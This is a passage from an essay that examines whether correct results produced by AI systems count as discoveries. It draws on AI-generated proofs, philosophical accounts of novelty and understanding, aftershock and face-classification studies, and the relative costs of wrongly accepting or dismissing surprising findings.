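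Other proofs soon followed. Anthropic released one, and Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted versions that gave up the best possible bound for a simpler argument. A post on Computational Complexity said by 28 October that it was safe to assume the hypothesis was false, although its author had not verified the proof himself. A month later, Cook (2026) reported a still simpler refutation in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. These later proofs are useful even if they borrow OpenAI's main idea, because many more people can check that idea when the argument is short.

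### The Kakeya conjecture

In another of the October results, OpenAI claims to have proved the local smoothing conjecture in every dimension. This is a stronger statement than the Kakeya conjecture, so a proof would settle Kakeya too. The Kakeya conjecture is that any set containing a unit-length needle in every direction must have the full dimension of the space around it. In three-dimensional space, for example, the set can't have a dimension of only 2.5. This must hold even though such a set in the plane can have an arbitrarily small area. Mathematicians had already proved the Kakeya conjecture in two dimensions and, in 2025, in three.

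Hindustan Times reported that OpenAI had released the AI's output for this result, so experts could begin to study it. Until they report on it, the general result is best treated as a claim by OpenAI, and the three-dimensional case as established separately.

### The Yang–Mills proof

The third October claim concerns Yang–Mills theory, which underlies the accepted description of three of the four known fundamental forces. To solve the Clay Institute's problem, mathematicians must prove that the theory exists in a precise sense and that it has a "mass gap", meaning that it allows no massless particles. OpenAI claimed to have proved that the theory exists, along with results about related theories. It gave its 1,147-page manuscript to a committee of five physicists instead of publishing it.

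According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the committee announced on 10 November that it was satisfied. Its members had checked that the Lean statement matched the problem, and they published about a million lines of Lean code. They said they did not claim to "fully understand" the written proof. The result does not address the mass gap. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem, called it a "very important milestone".

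*The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a post on a physics blog, argues that the formal statement is not the intended one. Physicists approximate the theory on a grid of points and then have to show what happens as the grid becomes finer. A compactness argument shows that some sequence of these approximations has a limit, but establishes little about it. Similarly, compactness guarantees that some of the terms in the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, and so on settle down to a limit, but that limit could be 0 or 1 depending on which terms are chosen. The official description excludes such "weak existence" unless the solver also proves properties of the limit, such as the mass gap. The post holds that OpenAI proved only weak existence.

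If that objection is right, the proof does not solve half of the Clay problem, even if every line of the Lean code is valid. The committee's approval and Witten's praise count in favour of the result, but neither answers the objection in detail. Whether the objection holds depends on what the formal theorem establishes about the limit, which specialists can examine because the code is public.

The committee later released the manuscript too. *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, from the same blog, calls the assessments of the related theories highly incomplete. It also rejects OpenAI's description of one of these theories as a "completion of the Standard Model", the accepted theory of particles. Its reason is that the construction has no Higgs field, which the Standard Model needs to give particles mass. A valid proof about the construction could not show whether OpenAI had described it fairly.

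### Proofs without a readable version

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude, the company's AI model, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He said the written proof was more than 250,000 pages long, but admitted three days later that this was a joke. The Lean code was real, and Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge's colleagues used Claude to shorten it from 17 million lines to about 76,000. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran several checking programs on the short version and found no errors, and Andrew Sutherland of MIT also obtained favourable results.

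The evidence that the intended statement has a valid proof is strong here. The Riemann hypothesis can be stated in a few lines of Lean using standard definitions, so comparing the Lean statement with the original is far easier than for Yang–Mills theory. But there was no finished written proof to compare with the code. By 22 November, Rubinstein had published a 265-page account of the ideas, with several steps still missing.

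A manuscript can also contain important claims that its Lean proof does not cover. On 24 November OpenAI published a paper on how quickly computers can multiply large tables of numbers. Fakti's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that the Lean code covers part of this result. Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University and Ryan Williams noticed that an intermediate step in the paper, which sets a minimum size for circuits that detect duplicates in a list, would itself solve a problem open since the early 1970s. OpenAI had not drawn attention to this step, and the Lean code does not fully verify it. A separate preprint on the same minimum size appeared on 4 December but had not yet been peer reviewed.

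## What must a correct result add to count as a discovery?

A correct theorem may be one that somebody else proved decades ago, or its proof may teach mathematicians almost nothing. So people who agree that a result is correct may still disagree about whether it is a discovery, because they disagree about how new it has to be and whether anyone has to understand it.

### How new is new enough?

In *What Kind of Novelties Can Machine Learning Possibly Generate?*, Ratti (2020) distinguishes three grades of novelty and asks which ones models can reach in molecular biology. Molecular biologists explain phenomena by describing mechanisms, such as the steps by which a protein switches off a gene, and they group similar mechanisms into families. The table follows Champion's summary of the grades and uses invented examples.

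| Grade | What changes | Invented example | Can models reach it in biology, on Ratti's view? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | A family of mechanisms gains a member | A known type of switch also controls a gene in liver cells | Yes |
| Stronger | The family itself needs revision | The switch works only with a second molecule that no account had included | In principle, but not in practice |
| Strongest | The concepts that biologists use to describe what they study | Biologists stop dividing DNA into genes as they do now | No |

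Ratti rules out the strongest grade because machine learning depends on concepts biologists already have. They use these concepts either to label the examples a program learns from or to interpret the groups it finds in unlabelled data. The middle grade fails in practice because biologists rely on existing theory to judge whether an unexpected output is reliable, so they are likely to reject a model that contradicts a mechanism. Ratti still thinks models can help people overcome their biases by searching more systematically through the hypotheses a theory allows.

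The argument about the middle grade seems too strong. Biologists can often test an unexpected output with an experiment that does not assume the disputed mechanism, and the result may lead them to reject the mechanism. Ratti's conclusion applies to cases where no such experiment is available.

Champion pairs Ratti with Florian Boge, another philosopher of science. Boge points out that a network can predict well even if nobody assigns any meaning to its internal values. To understand the subject from its predictions, scientists need to know beforehand what the inputs and outputs stand for, and have enough background knowledge to connect what the network learned with the thing they are studying. In a field with little theory, they lack that background knowledge. Boge thinks networks could still prompt a radical change of concepts in such a field, but probably only if people with the right unusual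 ideas happen to be around.

Champion finds the same argument behind both views: strong novelty means a change of concepts, and a model designed with existing concepts cannot change them much, so existing concepts in a model's design limit its novelty. She rejects the second premise because a label can identify something without explaining it. Suppose someone trains a model on a list of times labelled "high tide" and "low tide". The labels are ancient, but a pattern in the times could still lead a person who didn't know what causes tides to connect them with the Moon. Some labels also contain very little theory. Particle physicists can train a program with only the labels "background" and "anomaly", then look for traces of new particles among the anomalies.

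She also thinks that a result can matter a great deal without changing any concept. One of her examples is a 2024 study by the economists Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan of how judges decide whether to detain defendants before trial. They trained a model on more than 50,000 arrests in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, and found that the defendants' mug shots explained much of the variation in its predictions. To find out what in the faces mattered, they proceeded as follows:

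1. They generated pairs of artificial mug shots that were as alike as possible, except that the model gave the two faces very different probabilities of detention.
2. They asked people with no expertise in the subject to describe the differences. These people noticed that the faces with a lower predicted risk of detention were better groomed and heavier.
3. They had a different group rate real mug shots for these two features, which confirmed the link with the model's predictions.
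4. They checked whether the model had merely found what researchers already knew. Its predictions fitted the judges' actual decisions better than all the previously known visual traits combined, and adding those traits barely changed the weight on the model's predictions.

The labels in Ludwig and Mullainathan's study were ordinary court decisions. Ratti's scale would probably put the finding at the bottom, but Champion counts it as strong novelty because it made researchers aware of a true claim they had never considered. That seems reasonable, provided the claim is modest. The study found features that correlate with judges' decisions, but judges may be responding to something else that well-groomed defendants have in common. Ludwig and Mullainathan planned to investigate causes further.

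Champion is less convincing when she treats independence from theory as a form of strong novelty. In her example, astronomers had a program sort galaxies into ten new classes based on 49 measured attributes, without using the usual categories. The sorting method, k-means clustering, returns as many groups as its user requests, even from data that contain no groups. Avoiding the old categories is a good way to look for new ones, but it isn't evidence that the new ones are useful. Better evidence would be that the classes predict some property of galaxies that the astronomers had not used to make them.

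### Comparing a model with existing theory

Pizzochero and Ratti locate a model's novelty in the connection it finds between inputs and outputs, and they classify that connection by how it relates to the field's existing theory. Novelty by supply, which they rank highest, means that no theory connected the two. The retinal model fits this description, since ophthalmologists had no theory of how a photograph of the retina could reveal a patient's sex. Novelty by rivalry means that a theory exists but the model relies on different patterns. Novelty by improvement means that the model makes the same connection more reliably than the theory does. Their own network for detecting cancer in lymph nodes may combine rivalry and improvement, because it works from pixels, while pathologists use other criteria, and it might turn out to be more accurate than they are.

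They add that a connection is more novel the more it comes from fitting data and the less it comes from reasoning with background knowledge. This reflects a view that Ratti also defends in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness* (Termine, Ratti and Facchini, 2024), which argues that people build models mostly without regard to the theory of the subject, although the models still depend on theory in a weak sense. That view conflicts with Andrews's argument that machine learning depends on human assumptions.

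Who is right may not matter much for judging novelty. A network trained on records of falling stones could recover Galileo's law entirely from data and add nothing to physics. Whether a connection is new depends on what people in the field already know, however the model found it. Supply, rivalry and improvement are all judged against that existing knowledge, so they are more useful than the added remark about fitting data.

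The ranking also doesn't show how important a result is. A small improvement in flood forecasting could matter far more than a new but useless connection between two things. Champion likewise denies that enlarging a theory is always a weaker result than changing its concepts.

### What did the aftershock network discover?

A large earthquake, called the mainshock, usually sets off smaller ones, and seismologists find it hard to predict where these aftershocks will occur. A standard criterion, the Coulomb stress change, starts from the way the mainshock alters the forces on nearby faults. A fault comes closer to slipping if the stress along it grows, or if the stress that clamps it shut falls:

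ΔC = Δτ + μ × Δσ

Here Δτ is the change in stress along the fault, Δσ is the reduction in clamping stress, and μ measures friction. The criterion predicts aftershocks where ΔC is positive.

In 2018, Phoebe DeVries and colleagues trained a deep network to predict aftershock locations from calculated stress changes. Champion reports an AUC of 0.849 for the network and 0.583 for the existing theory.

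DeVries and colleagues then studied the map of the network's predictions and identified three simple physical quantities that account for nearly all the variation in them. One was the sum of the sizes of the stress changes, ignoring whether each is positive or negative. An invented example, with μ = 0.4 and stresses in megapascals, shows why this could work better than the Coulomb criterion:

| Place | Δτ | Δσ | Coulomb change ΔC | Sum of sizes |
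|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the mainshock, pushed towards slipping | +0.3 | +0.1 | +0.34 | 0.4 |
| Near the mainshock, pushed away from slipping | −0.3 | −0.1 | −0.34 | 0.4 |
| Far away | +0.003 | +0.001 | +0.0034 | 0.004 |

The Coulomb criterion ranks the distant place above one of the nearby places. The sum of sizes scores both nearby places far above the distant one, which is much better if aftershocks occur all around the fault that slipped. But ranking places by their distance from the fault would give nearly the same result, because stress changes shrink with distance.

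In 2019 Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo matched the network's AUC of about 0.85 using a logistic regression with two adjustable values, compared with more than 13,000 in the network. They also made good predictions from two measured quantities, the distance from the fault rupture and the average distance the fault had slipped, without calculating any stresses.

The network predicts aftershocks much better than the Coulomb criterion does, and it predicts a different pattern because it largely ignores the sign of the stress changes. It adds much less to what seismologists already knew informally, which is that aftershocks cluster around the rupture. Champion uses the case to illustrate "blindness reduction", meaning that a result reduces uncertainty about whether an idea is worth pursuing. Because the criterion did little better than chance, it was unclear whether any physical quantity would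 predict aftershocks well. But that uncertainty looks large only when the baseline is a weak criterion. If the team had started with distance and slip, the network's score would have surprised hardly anyone.

I would not say that the deep network discovered a complex law of aftershocks. The case exposed a serious weakness in the Coulomb criterion, but the simple regression is enough to show it. Two models with equal AUCs can still use different information, but here the simple stress quantities also reproduce the network's predictions almost completely. The network did give people a reason to look, and DeVries and colleagues deserve credit for the quantities they found when they looked.

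### Correct but already known

Champion borrows creativity researcher Margaret Boden's distinction between an idea that is new to whoever has it and one that is new in history. A model or its users can easily mistake the first for the second.

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, an executive at OpenAI, announced that the company's GPT-5 model had solved ten previously unsolved problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs a website listing Erdős's problems, objected that "open" on his site means only that he does not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions in papers that other mathematicians had already published. Weil deleted his announcement.

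A formal check of the proofs would not have caught this mistake, because the solutions were not in doubt. The claim that they were new was based on a label on a website. The mathematicians who wrote the papers made the discoveries, but the search was still useful, since old solutions can be hard to find when their authors used different terms or were working on another problem.

If a careful search of the literature finds no earlier version of a result, that is some evidence, though not proof, that the result is new. Suppose 30% of the problems on a list of open problems have a published solution somewhere, and a careful search finds a published solution 80% of the time when one exists. If the search finds nothing for a problem, the chance that it has a published solution falls from 30% to about 8%. Language models make it harder to tell whether a result is new, because a model may reproduce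 a solution from its training text without anybody noticing.

A literature search won't find earlier work that is unpublished. Suppose a company announces that its model has helped discover a new system of enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions in cells. A research group then replies that it had already studied the system for years and had shared its unpublished findings with the model.

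Such a dispute would be about credit and novelty, and both sides could be right about the enzymes themselves. If the group's account were correct, the question would be what the model added to the findings it received. It might have repeated them, or combined them with other data to reach a conclusion the group had not drawn. Comparing the model's outputs with a dated record of what the group shared would help settle this. Another test would be to give the same model only public data. If it still identified the system, the group's findings would not have been necessary, although the group would still have known about the system first.

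### Does opacity prevent understanding?

Even when a result is correct and new, people may not understand why it holds. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan (2022) argues that the main obstacle to understanding is usually a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon it represents, rather than the model's opacity.

Sullivan starts with a simple model of segregation that the economist Thomas Schelling published in 1971. Two kinds of coin lie on a checkerboard, and a coin moves to the nearest free square if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind. After several rounds the board is segregated, although the rule lets every coin stay in a minority. The model shows how a city could become segregated through individual preferences alone. It does not show that any city did, and it was many years before researchers gathered some limited evidence that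 people move for such reasons. Sullivan calls the lack of such evidence "link uncertainty". Nobody needed to know how a computer carried out the moves, before or after the evidence arrived.

She then compares three neural networks that she considers equally opaque. One identifies skin cancer from photographs of moles. Doctors already have extensive evidence that a mole's appearance is related to cancer, so the network can help them explain why a particular mole needs a biopsy.

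Another network, Deep Patient, learned from the medical records of about 700,000 people and predicted 78 medical problems, including schizophrenia. It was surprisingly bad at predicting diabetes without complications. Its developers suspected that doctors test for diabetes so routinely that how often a patient is tested reveals little about whether they will develop it. This suggests that for other diseases the network relies partly on doctors' decisions to order tests. Deep Patient shows that medical records can be used to predict disease, but Sullivan thinks it can't yet explain why a patient falls ill.

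The last network predicts whether a person is gay or straight from photographs on dating websites. With five photographs per person, it reached an AUC of 0.91 for men and 0.83 for women. Its developers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence both sexual orientation and the shape of the face. But they acknowledged that the network also used features that reflect culture, such as grooming and poses in profile pictures. Sullivan concludes that, however accurate the network is, it does not help us understand the origins of sexual orientation.

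The comparison gives good reason to think that evidence for the link matters. It doesn't show that opacity is harmless, because researchers have to know roughly what a network responds to before they can gather that evidence. Boge's view is more helpful because he separates how a network learns from what it has learned, and thinks that ignorance of what it has learned can prevent scientists from understanding their subject.

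Physicists can sometimes find out what information a network uses without tracing how its weights process that information. In 2018 Spencer Chang and colleagues trained networks to spot a hypothetical new particle in simulated collisions. They then adjusted the data so that one measurable quantity, the particle's reconstructed mass, no longer carried any information, and trained again. For one version of the particle, the network could no longer distinguish it from the background. For another version, the network kept some of its ability until they removed a second quantity, related to the angles at which particles fly out. This method worked only because the researchers already knew which quantities to remove.

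With a surprising result, scientists often don't have a list of known features to check. Dermatologists knew what to look for in a mole, but nobody can yet name the feature of the retina that reveals a patient's sex, so there is no specific link to test. Sullivan is right that people can learn from a computation without following every step, but they need some idea of which pattern it picked up, and they usually lack this for the most surprising results.

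### The Navier–Stokes proof

Sullivan leaves the case of mathematics open, since connecting a model to a mathematical fact may take something other than observations. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof shows that a mathematical result, too, can be correct without adding much understanding. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), updated two weeks after the announcement, reports that mathematicians generally accepted the proof, largely because it had been checked in Lean, but said it had taught them very little.

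James Maynard of the University of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, complained that the manuscript does not explain which parts are important, which are routine, or how the ideas fit together. He thought it could help the field after serious rewriting. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University called it "a terribly written paper".

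Buckmaster is not a neutral judge. He had been working towards a solution with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, and he believes that OpenAI knew more about their approach than it admitted. OpenAI denies using their prompts or proofs. Buckmaster also said that OpenAI's rush to announce an answer forced him to publish preliminary results, which he admits are not very well written either. Haste may therefore explain some of the trouble. Two weeks is also a short time to digest 166 pages of difficult mathematics by any author.

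The complaint is still serious, because most mathematicians did not study the problem just to get a yes or no. Buckmaster told NPR that deeper insight into the equations would probably provide new tools for understanding complicated flows, which could lead to better models of turbulence and of the lift on aircraft wings. Knowing only that some contrived force can make a fluid's speed grow without limit does not provide those tools. Maynard said the problem had always been about the human understanding behind an answer.

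### Is a truth that nobody understands a discovery?

One answer is that a correct result counts as a discovery if it is new and well supported, even if nobody can explain it. Doctors used aspirin for decades before John Vane and his colleagues explained in 1971 how it works, and it would be odd to say that nobody had discovered until then that aspirin relieves pain. Mathematicians can also use a theorem without understanding its proof, either to prove other theorems or as a reason to stop trying to disprove it.

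The other answer is that a discovery must give people insight, at least in subjects where insight is the aim. Mathematicians often choose a problem because they expect the solution to require new ideas. If nobody can find those ideas in a proof, mathematicians have the answer but not the insight they wanted. The aspirin example is a weaker objection to this view, because a patient wants pain relief and can get it without an explanation.

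Buckner, who asked whether science should keep the unnatural features that networks find, takes a position between these answers. He treats being understandable to people as one virtue of an explanation among several. On this view, being hard to understand counts against an explanation, but scientists might reasonably accept it if it is much better in other respects, such as the accuracy of its predictions.

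Buckner's point is about explanations, but a result can be a discovery without being an explanation. OpenAI's system can have discovered that a forced fluid can blow up even if nobody has yet learned much about why. It therefore seems better to accept the first answer and say exactly what was discovered. The second answer also awkwardly implies that a result could become a discovery long after people knew it was true, simply because somebody wrote a clearer proof.

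## What is risked by defending a surprising result, or by dismissing it?

If scientists may accept results that nobody understands, they need some other protection against accepting false ones. People who defend a surprising result can unknowingly remove that protection by relying on a reply that could be used against any objection.

### A defence that answers everything

Suppose a neural network diagnoses a disease in 100 patients whom doctors consider healthy. Specialists find nothing on the scans, and the developers reply that the model detects patterns people can't see. That is reasonable, since experts can miss real patterns. Then biopsies show no disease, and the developers say it is at a stage pathologists can't recognise. Five years later the patients are still well, and the developers say that medicine lacks the concepts for what the network found. Any one of these replies could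 be true, but if the developers are willing to give all of them, no observation could count against their claim.

The same habit also destroys the evidence in favour of the claim. Let H be the claim and E a favourable test result. The probability of H today has to equal the average of the probabilities it would have after each possible outcome:

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

Suppose the developers give H a 30% chance and think the biopsies are as likely to confirm it as not. If a confirmation would raise H to 50%, clean biopsies must lower it to 10%, because the two outcomes have to average 30%. If the developers insist that clean biopsies would leave H at 30%, they must also accept that a confirmation would leave it there.

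Someone who defends a result by saying that people can't see the pattern can keep the claim testable by adding a prediction that could fail. The developers could predict that the pattern will also appear in images from another make of scanner, or that more of the 100 patients will fall ill within five years than in a group of 100 similar patients whom the network cleared. Nobody has to see the pattern to check either prediction. Similarly, move 37 baffled the commentators, but the game's result was still a test that AlphaGo could have failed.

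The reply is also relevant only to objections about what people can see, such as "experts see nothing in these scans". It doesn't address the objection that the ill patients were scanned on a different machine.

### The face-classification study

Good and bad defences both appear in the dispute over a network mentioned earlier, which predicts from dating photographs whether a person is gay or straight. Wang and Kosinski, who published the study in 2018, collected 35,326 photographs from public profiles on an American dating website, all of white people who described themselves as gay or straight. They used an existing face recognition network, whose original task was to tell whether two pictures show the same person, to turn each photograph into a list of numbers. They then trained a model to predict sexual orientation from those numbers. With one photograph per person, the model's AUC was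 0.81 for men and 0.71 for women, compared with 0.61 and 0.54 for human judges.

Wang and Kosinski also averaged the faces that the model rated most likely to be gay or straight. The "gay" male average had a narrower jaw, a longer nose and a larger forehead than the "straight" one, while the "lesbian" average had a larger jaw and a smaller forehead. They connected these differences with the prenatal hormone theory, and The Conversation's *Gay-identifying AI tells us more about stereotypes than the origins of sexuality* quotes them as claiming "strong support" for it.

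Kosinski and Wang were more cautious in *Author Note*, a later reply to critics. They write that their findings do not prove the hormone theory, and that the findings are more credible because they agree with it. A theory can support findings in this way, but only weakly if a rival explanation predicts the same faces.

### Makeup, glasses and camera angle

Such a rival came from Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Margaret Mitchell, both then at Google, and the psychologist Alexander Todorov. They surveyed Americans about their appearance and sexual orientation. Agüera y Arcas, in *Who Are We Now*, describes a simple rule for telling which of two women is a lesbian. If only one of them wears eyeshadow, guess that she is the straight one, and otherwise flip a coin. This is right 63% of the time. If a share p of straight women and a share q of lesbians wear eyeshadow, the rule's accuracy is:

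1/2 + (p − q)/2

So a 26-percentage-point difference in one habit is enough to close more than half the gap between guessing and the model's 71% accuracy. Adding six more yes-or-no questions, about things like hair length and lipstick, raised the accuracy to 70%.

The difference in jaw shape could come from the camera angle. A photograph taken from below makes the chin look larger and the nose shorter, and one taken from above does the reverse. Agüera y Arcas cites a study of profile pictures on the dating app Tinder, in which heterosexual men were more than twice as likely as women to shoot from below, and women were about 50% more likely than men to shoot from above. If gay men and lesbians hold the camera closer to eye level, their average faces would differ from straight people's in the directions that Wang and Kosinski found, even if their bone structure were the same.

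The survey shows that presentation could produce a score similar to the model's score for women, but not that the model used presentation. There is no matching figure for men, for whom the model did better. Two of the seven questions are also about things that a photograph shows only indirectly, namely whether a woman works outdoors and whether she likes how she looks in glasses.

Kosinski and Wang have several replies, most of them testable. They argue that a network trained to recognise the same person in different pictures should ignore features that are easy to change. But glasses help identify someone who wears them in every picture, so this training gives no reason to expect the network to ignore lasting habits. They also report that the outline of the face alone gave over 70% accuracy for men and over 60% for women. This is better evidence for a difference in face shape, although the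 outline also changes with the camera angle. Their heat maps show that the model responded to the face and not the background, but this doesn't rule out the influence of eyeshadow or glasses, which are on the face.

The model was similarly accurate on Facebook pictures. Agüera y Arcas objects that people choose their own Facebook pictures too. In an earlier study, human judges identified gay men about 58% of the time from pictures the men had posted themselves, but only 52% of the time from pictures posted by friends.

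The *Author Note* makes the untestable defence only in passing. Kosinski and Wang suggest that people may have "a limited ability to detect or interpret the cues", a limit that algorithms need not share. This explains why human judges did badly. It would not answer the argument about eyeshadow, and to their credit Kosinski and Wang don't use it for that.

### What the replication settled

Leuner (2019), in *A Replication Study*, repeated the work with about 20,000 new photographs from many countries, mostly of white and Asian people.

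| Test | AUC for men | AUC for women |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and Kosinski, three photographs per person | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Leuner, three photographs per person | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Leuner, one photograph blurred to 5 × 5 pixels | 0.63 | 0.72 |

The signal is therefore not peculiar to one data set. But the new model did better on women, whereas the original did better on men. Leuner suggests that this may be because the new collection included some straight transgender women. In the original study, the outline of the face was also at least as informative as any other part, while in the replication the eyes were the most informative and the outline was among the least. If hormones had shaped people's jaws, the outline should probably have been informative in both studies, though the two groups of people were too different for this to be decisive.

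The result from the blurred pictures is the hardest to reconcile with the biological interpretation. A model could do better than guessing from twenty-five coloured squares, which hold almost no information about the shape of a nose. Leuner lists possible causes, including makeup, lighting, natural differences in skin brightness, and the way different phones and websites compress pictures.

Other checks gave evidence against the simplest versions of the rival explanation. The AUC for men was still about 0.67 when equal shares of gay and straight men had facial hair, and about the same when equal shares wore glasses. Head angle was only weakly related to orientation, with a largest correlation of 0.16. But Leuner tested each angle separately, so the angles could still predict orientation better in combination.

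In one test, three people deliberately changed their makeup, facial hair, glasses or pose between two photographs. All three of Leuner's models gave both pictures of each person the same label. Leuner puts the chance of this at 1 in 512, assuming the models are independent. But the models learned from the same collection, and if they always agreed with one another, the chance would be 1 in 8.

There is good evidence that photographs people choose of themselves carry a signal of sexual orientation, but the cause is still unknown. A fairer test of the biological claim would be to photograph volunteers with the same camera, angle, lighting and expression, and without makeup or glasses. If the model then did no better than chance, the earlier scores would no longer support the hormone explanation. If it still did well, most explanations based on how people present themselves would be less plausible,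 though the cause might still not be hormones.

### Reviving discredited sciences

Physiognomy is the old practice of reading people's character from their faces. In 2024 Mel Andrews, Andrew Smart and Abeba Birhane argued that machine learning is bringing it back into the scientific literature, because a model's apparent objectivity makes baseless ideas look respectable. They think this poor science is connected to social harm, since people can use its results to justify treating a group badly.

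A study of "criminal" faces supports their worry. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang claimed that a network could recognise convicted criminals from a portrait with nearly 90% accuracy. According to Agüera y Arcas, the data were 730 pictures of men whom Chinese authorities had convicted of crimes or were seeking, and 1,126 internet pictures of other men. In the examples that Wu and Zhang printed, the "non-criminals" all wear white collars and look friendlier. The study has the same flaw as the COVID-19 detectors, because its two classes came from separate collections.

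Kosinski and Wang reply that physiognomists had no good evidence, but that a claim made without evidence may still be right by accident. They add that people judge some traits from faces slightly better than chance. They are right that a claim's bad origins don't refute it. But a long history of failures is a reason to start with a low probability, and judging better than chance is weak evidence if the judges saw pictures that the subjects had chosen. The argument of Andrews, Smart and Birhane works best as a reason to demand stronger evidence. It is not a good reason to reject every such finding unexamined, because that would have meant rejecting the signal that Leuner confirmed.

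### Illusions of understanding

The average faces in the 2018 study look like an explanation of the model, so readers may feel they understand it. The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett warned of this in *Nature* in 2024. They describe scientists who use AI and believe they understand a subject better than they do, or think they are exploring every possible hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit the tools. Scientists may also treat a model as objective, although it reflects the perspectives of its makers and those in its data.

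Part of their case rests on older psychology research. In experiments published in 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, then had them write out an explanation. Most lowered their ratings afterwards. The experiments support the warning, but they don't show how often scientists misjudge their grasp of a neural network. They do suggest an easy remedy: make researchers write down how the supposed cause would produce the model's score. Anyone who did this for the hormone theory would have to explain the 25 coloured squares.

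Matteo Pasquinelli and Vladan Joler, who study the history and politics of AI, describe a related danger as "apophenia", which means seeing patterns in unrelated things. The term doesn't quite fit the face model, because the pattern recurred in new data and can't be noise. It better describes a person who looks at two blurry average faces and sees the effects of hormones.

### Claims that cost less to make than to check

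The amount of checking to be done is growing. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun et al., 2026) reports that one automated system wrote complete research papers for about $15 each, and that another produced 100 papers in 228 hours. If a specialist needs one working day to check a paper, those nine and a half days of output would take 100 working days to check. *Quo Vadis* (Jedlička, 2026) cites a count of about 80,000 AI-related publications in the natural sciences in 2025, over a quarter more than the year before. That count includes plenty of sound work by people, so it measures the load on reviewers, not the number of errors.

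Ma (2026) explains in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* that a plausible paper used to take months of skilled work, which discouraged people from writing worthless ones. AI has removed much of that work, but a reviewer still has to find each claim, locate its evidence and work out the unstated assumptions. Ma calls the result "epistemic pollution", an accumulation of papers that look sound but aren't reliable. Reviewers are turning to AI too, and Ma cites a report in *Nature* that AI had generated 21% of the reviews for one major AI conference.

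Ma says better models may not solve this, because careless authors can keep using worse ones and each new paper needs its own check. That seems too pessimistic for fields where a computer can do much of the checking, as with Lean proofs, but no program can do the same for an empirical claim. Ma proposes that authors publish a map of their argument with the paper, linking each claim to its evidence and assumptions, so reviewers can check one link at a time.

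These risks are a reason to put the burden of proof on the person who makes a surprising claim. "Prove me wrong" was always a poor defence, and it is worse when a claim that cost $15 to produce takes a specialist a week to refute.

### The costs of dismissal

A sceptic can be just as immune to evidence. In the race study, Gichoya and colleagues tested body build, recorded disease, bone density and several other suspected confounders, and none accounted for the networks' scores. If someone answers every such test with "then it must be some other confounder", no evidence can count in favour of the result. Agüera y Arcas did better by naming makeup, glasses and camera angle as possible confounders, which other people could then test.

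Dismissing a surprising result can also leave experts' mistakes uncorrected. Suppose experts answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, a model answers 95% correctly, and their errors are independent. If the experts' answers are used as the answer key, the model scores only 86%, because it agrees with the experts when both are right (85.5%) or both are wrong (0.5%). A program that copied every expert answer, including the mistakes, would score 100%. A developer who relied on these scores would discard the more accurate model without realizing it.

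When a network disagrees with experts, researchers can compare both with something other than expert opinion. In 2021 Emma Pierson and colleagues did this for arthritis of the knee. Black patients report more pain than white patients whose X-rays radiologists grade as equally severe. The extra pain might come from something outside the knee, such as stress. Pierson and colleagues trained a network to predict patients' own reports of pain from the X-rays. The radiologists' grades accounted for 9% of the racial difference in pain, and the network's predictions accounted for 43%. If this is right, the X-rays contained signs of painful damage that the standard grades missed, and doctors who dismissed the network would go on undertreating some patients. A critic could raise the good, testable objection that networks can recognise race in X-rays and might use it as a shortcut to predict pain.

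Wrongly dismissed results are also harder to discover than wrongly accepted ones. After *Nature* published the cancer microbiome study, other teams used its data, and some noticed the impossible microbes. If the journal had rejected a true result, fewer people would have worked on it, and there might have been no later failure to reveal the mistake. Credulity therefore probably looks more common in the known cases, relative to excessive doubt, than it really is.

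### How probable is probable enough?

Which mistake to risk depends on what each would cost. Let p be the probability that a result is true. Let A be the cost of accepting it if it is false, and R the cost of rejecting it if it is true, each measured against making the right choice. Accepting then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × A, and rejecting has an expected cost of p × R. Accepting is cheaper when:

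p > A/(A + R)

If accepting a false result and rejecting a true one are equally harmful, the threshold for accepting a result is a 50% probability that it is true. The threshold rises to 90% if accepting a false result is nine times as harmful as rejecting a true one, and falls to 10% if rejecting a true result is nine times as harmful as accepting a false one.

A result can be likely enough to justify another experiment but not likely enough to act on. In the lab that searched medical images for new signs of disease, a positive finding had a 14% chance of being real after the first test. Suppose a follow-up experiment costs $50,000, and abandoning a real sign would forfeit $950,000 of benefit after paying for the experiment. The experiment is then worth running if the chance that the sign is real exceeds 50,000/(50,000 + 950,000), or 5%, which it does. Suppose also that treating patients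 based on a false sign is nine times as bad as failing to use a true one. Doctors should then wait until the sign is at least 90% likely to be real. An independent repeat with a positive result raises the probability to 72%, which is still too low, and a second raises it to about 98%. If the first repeat shares a flaw with the original test, it raises the probability to only 21%. A lab that dismissed all its first positive findings would be right about 86% of the time, but it would discard eight real signs of disease.

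In the face study, how strong the evidence must be depends on the claim. Warning people that their photographs may reveal their orientation does little harm if the warning is mistaken, but it could matter a great deal if it is correct, since homosexuality was still a crime in 67 countries in 2022, according to Agüera y Arcas. Kosinski and Wang rightly point out that this risk exists even if the whole signal comes from grooming. Privacy International's *Questions continue about study claiming that AI can infer sexual orientation* reports that their critics saw the danger more in mass surveillance than in AI, which is a disagreement about the remedy. The hormone theory needs much better evidence, because people may base both research and prejudice on it.

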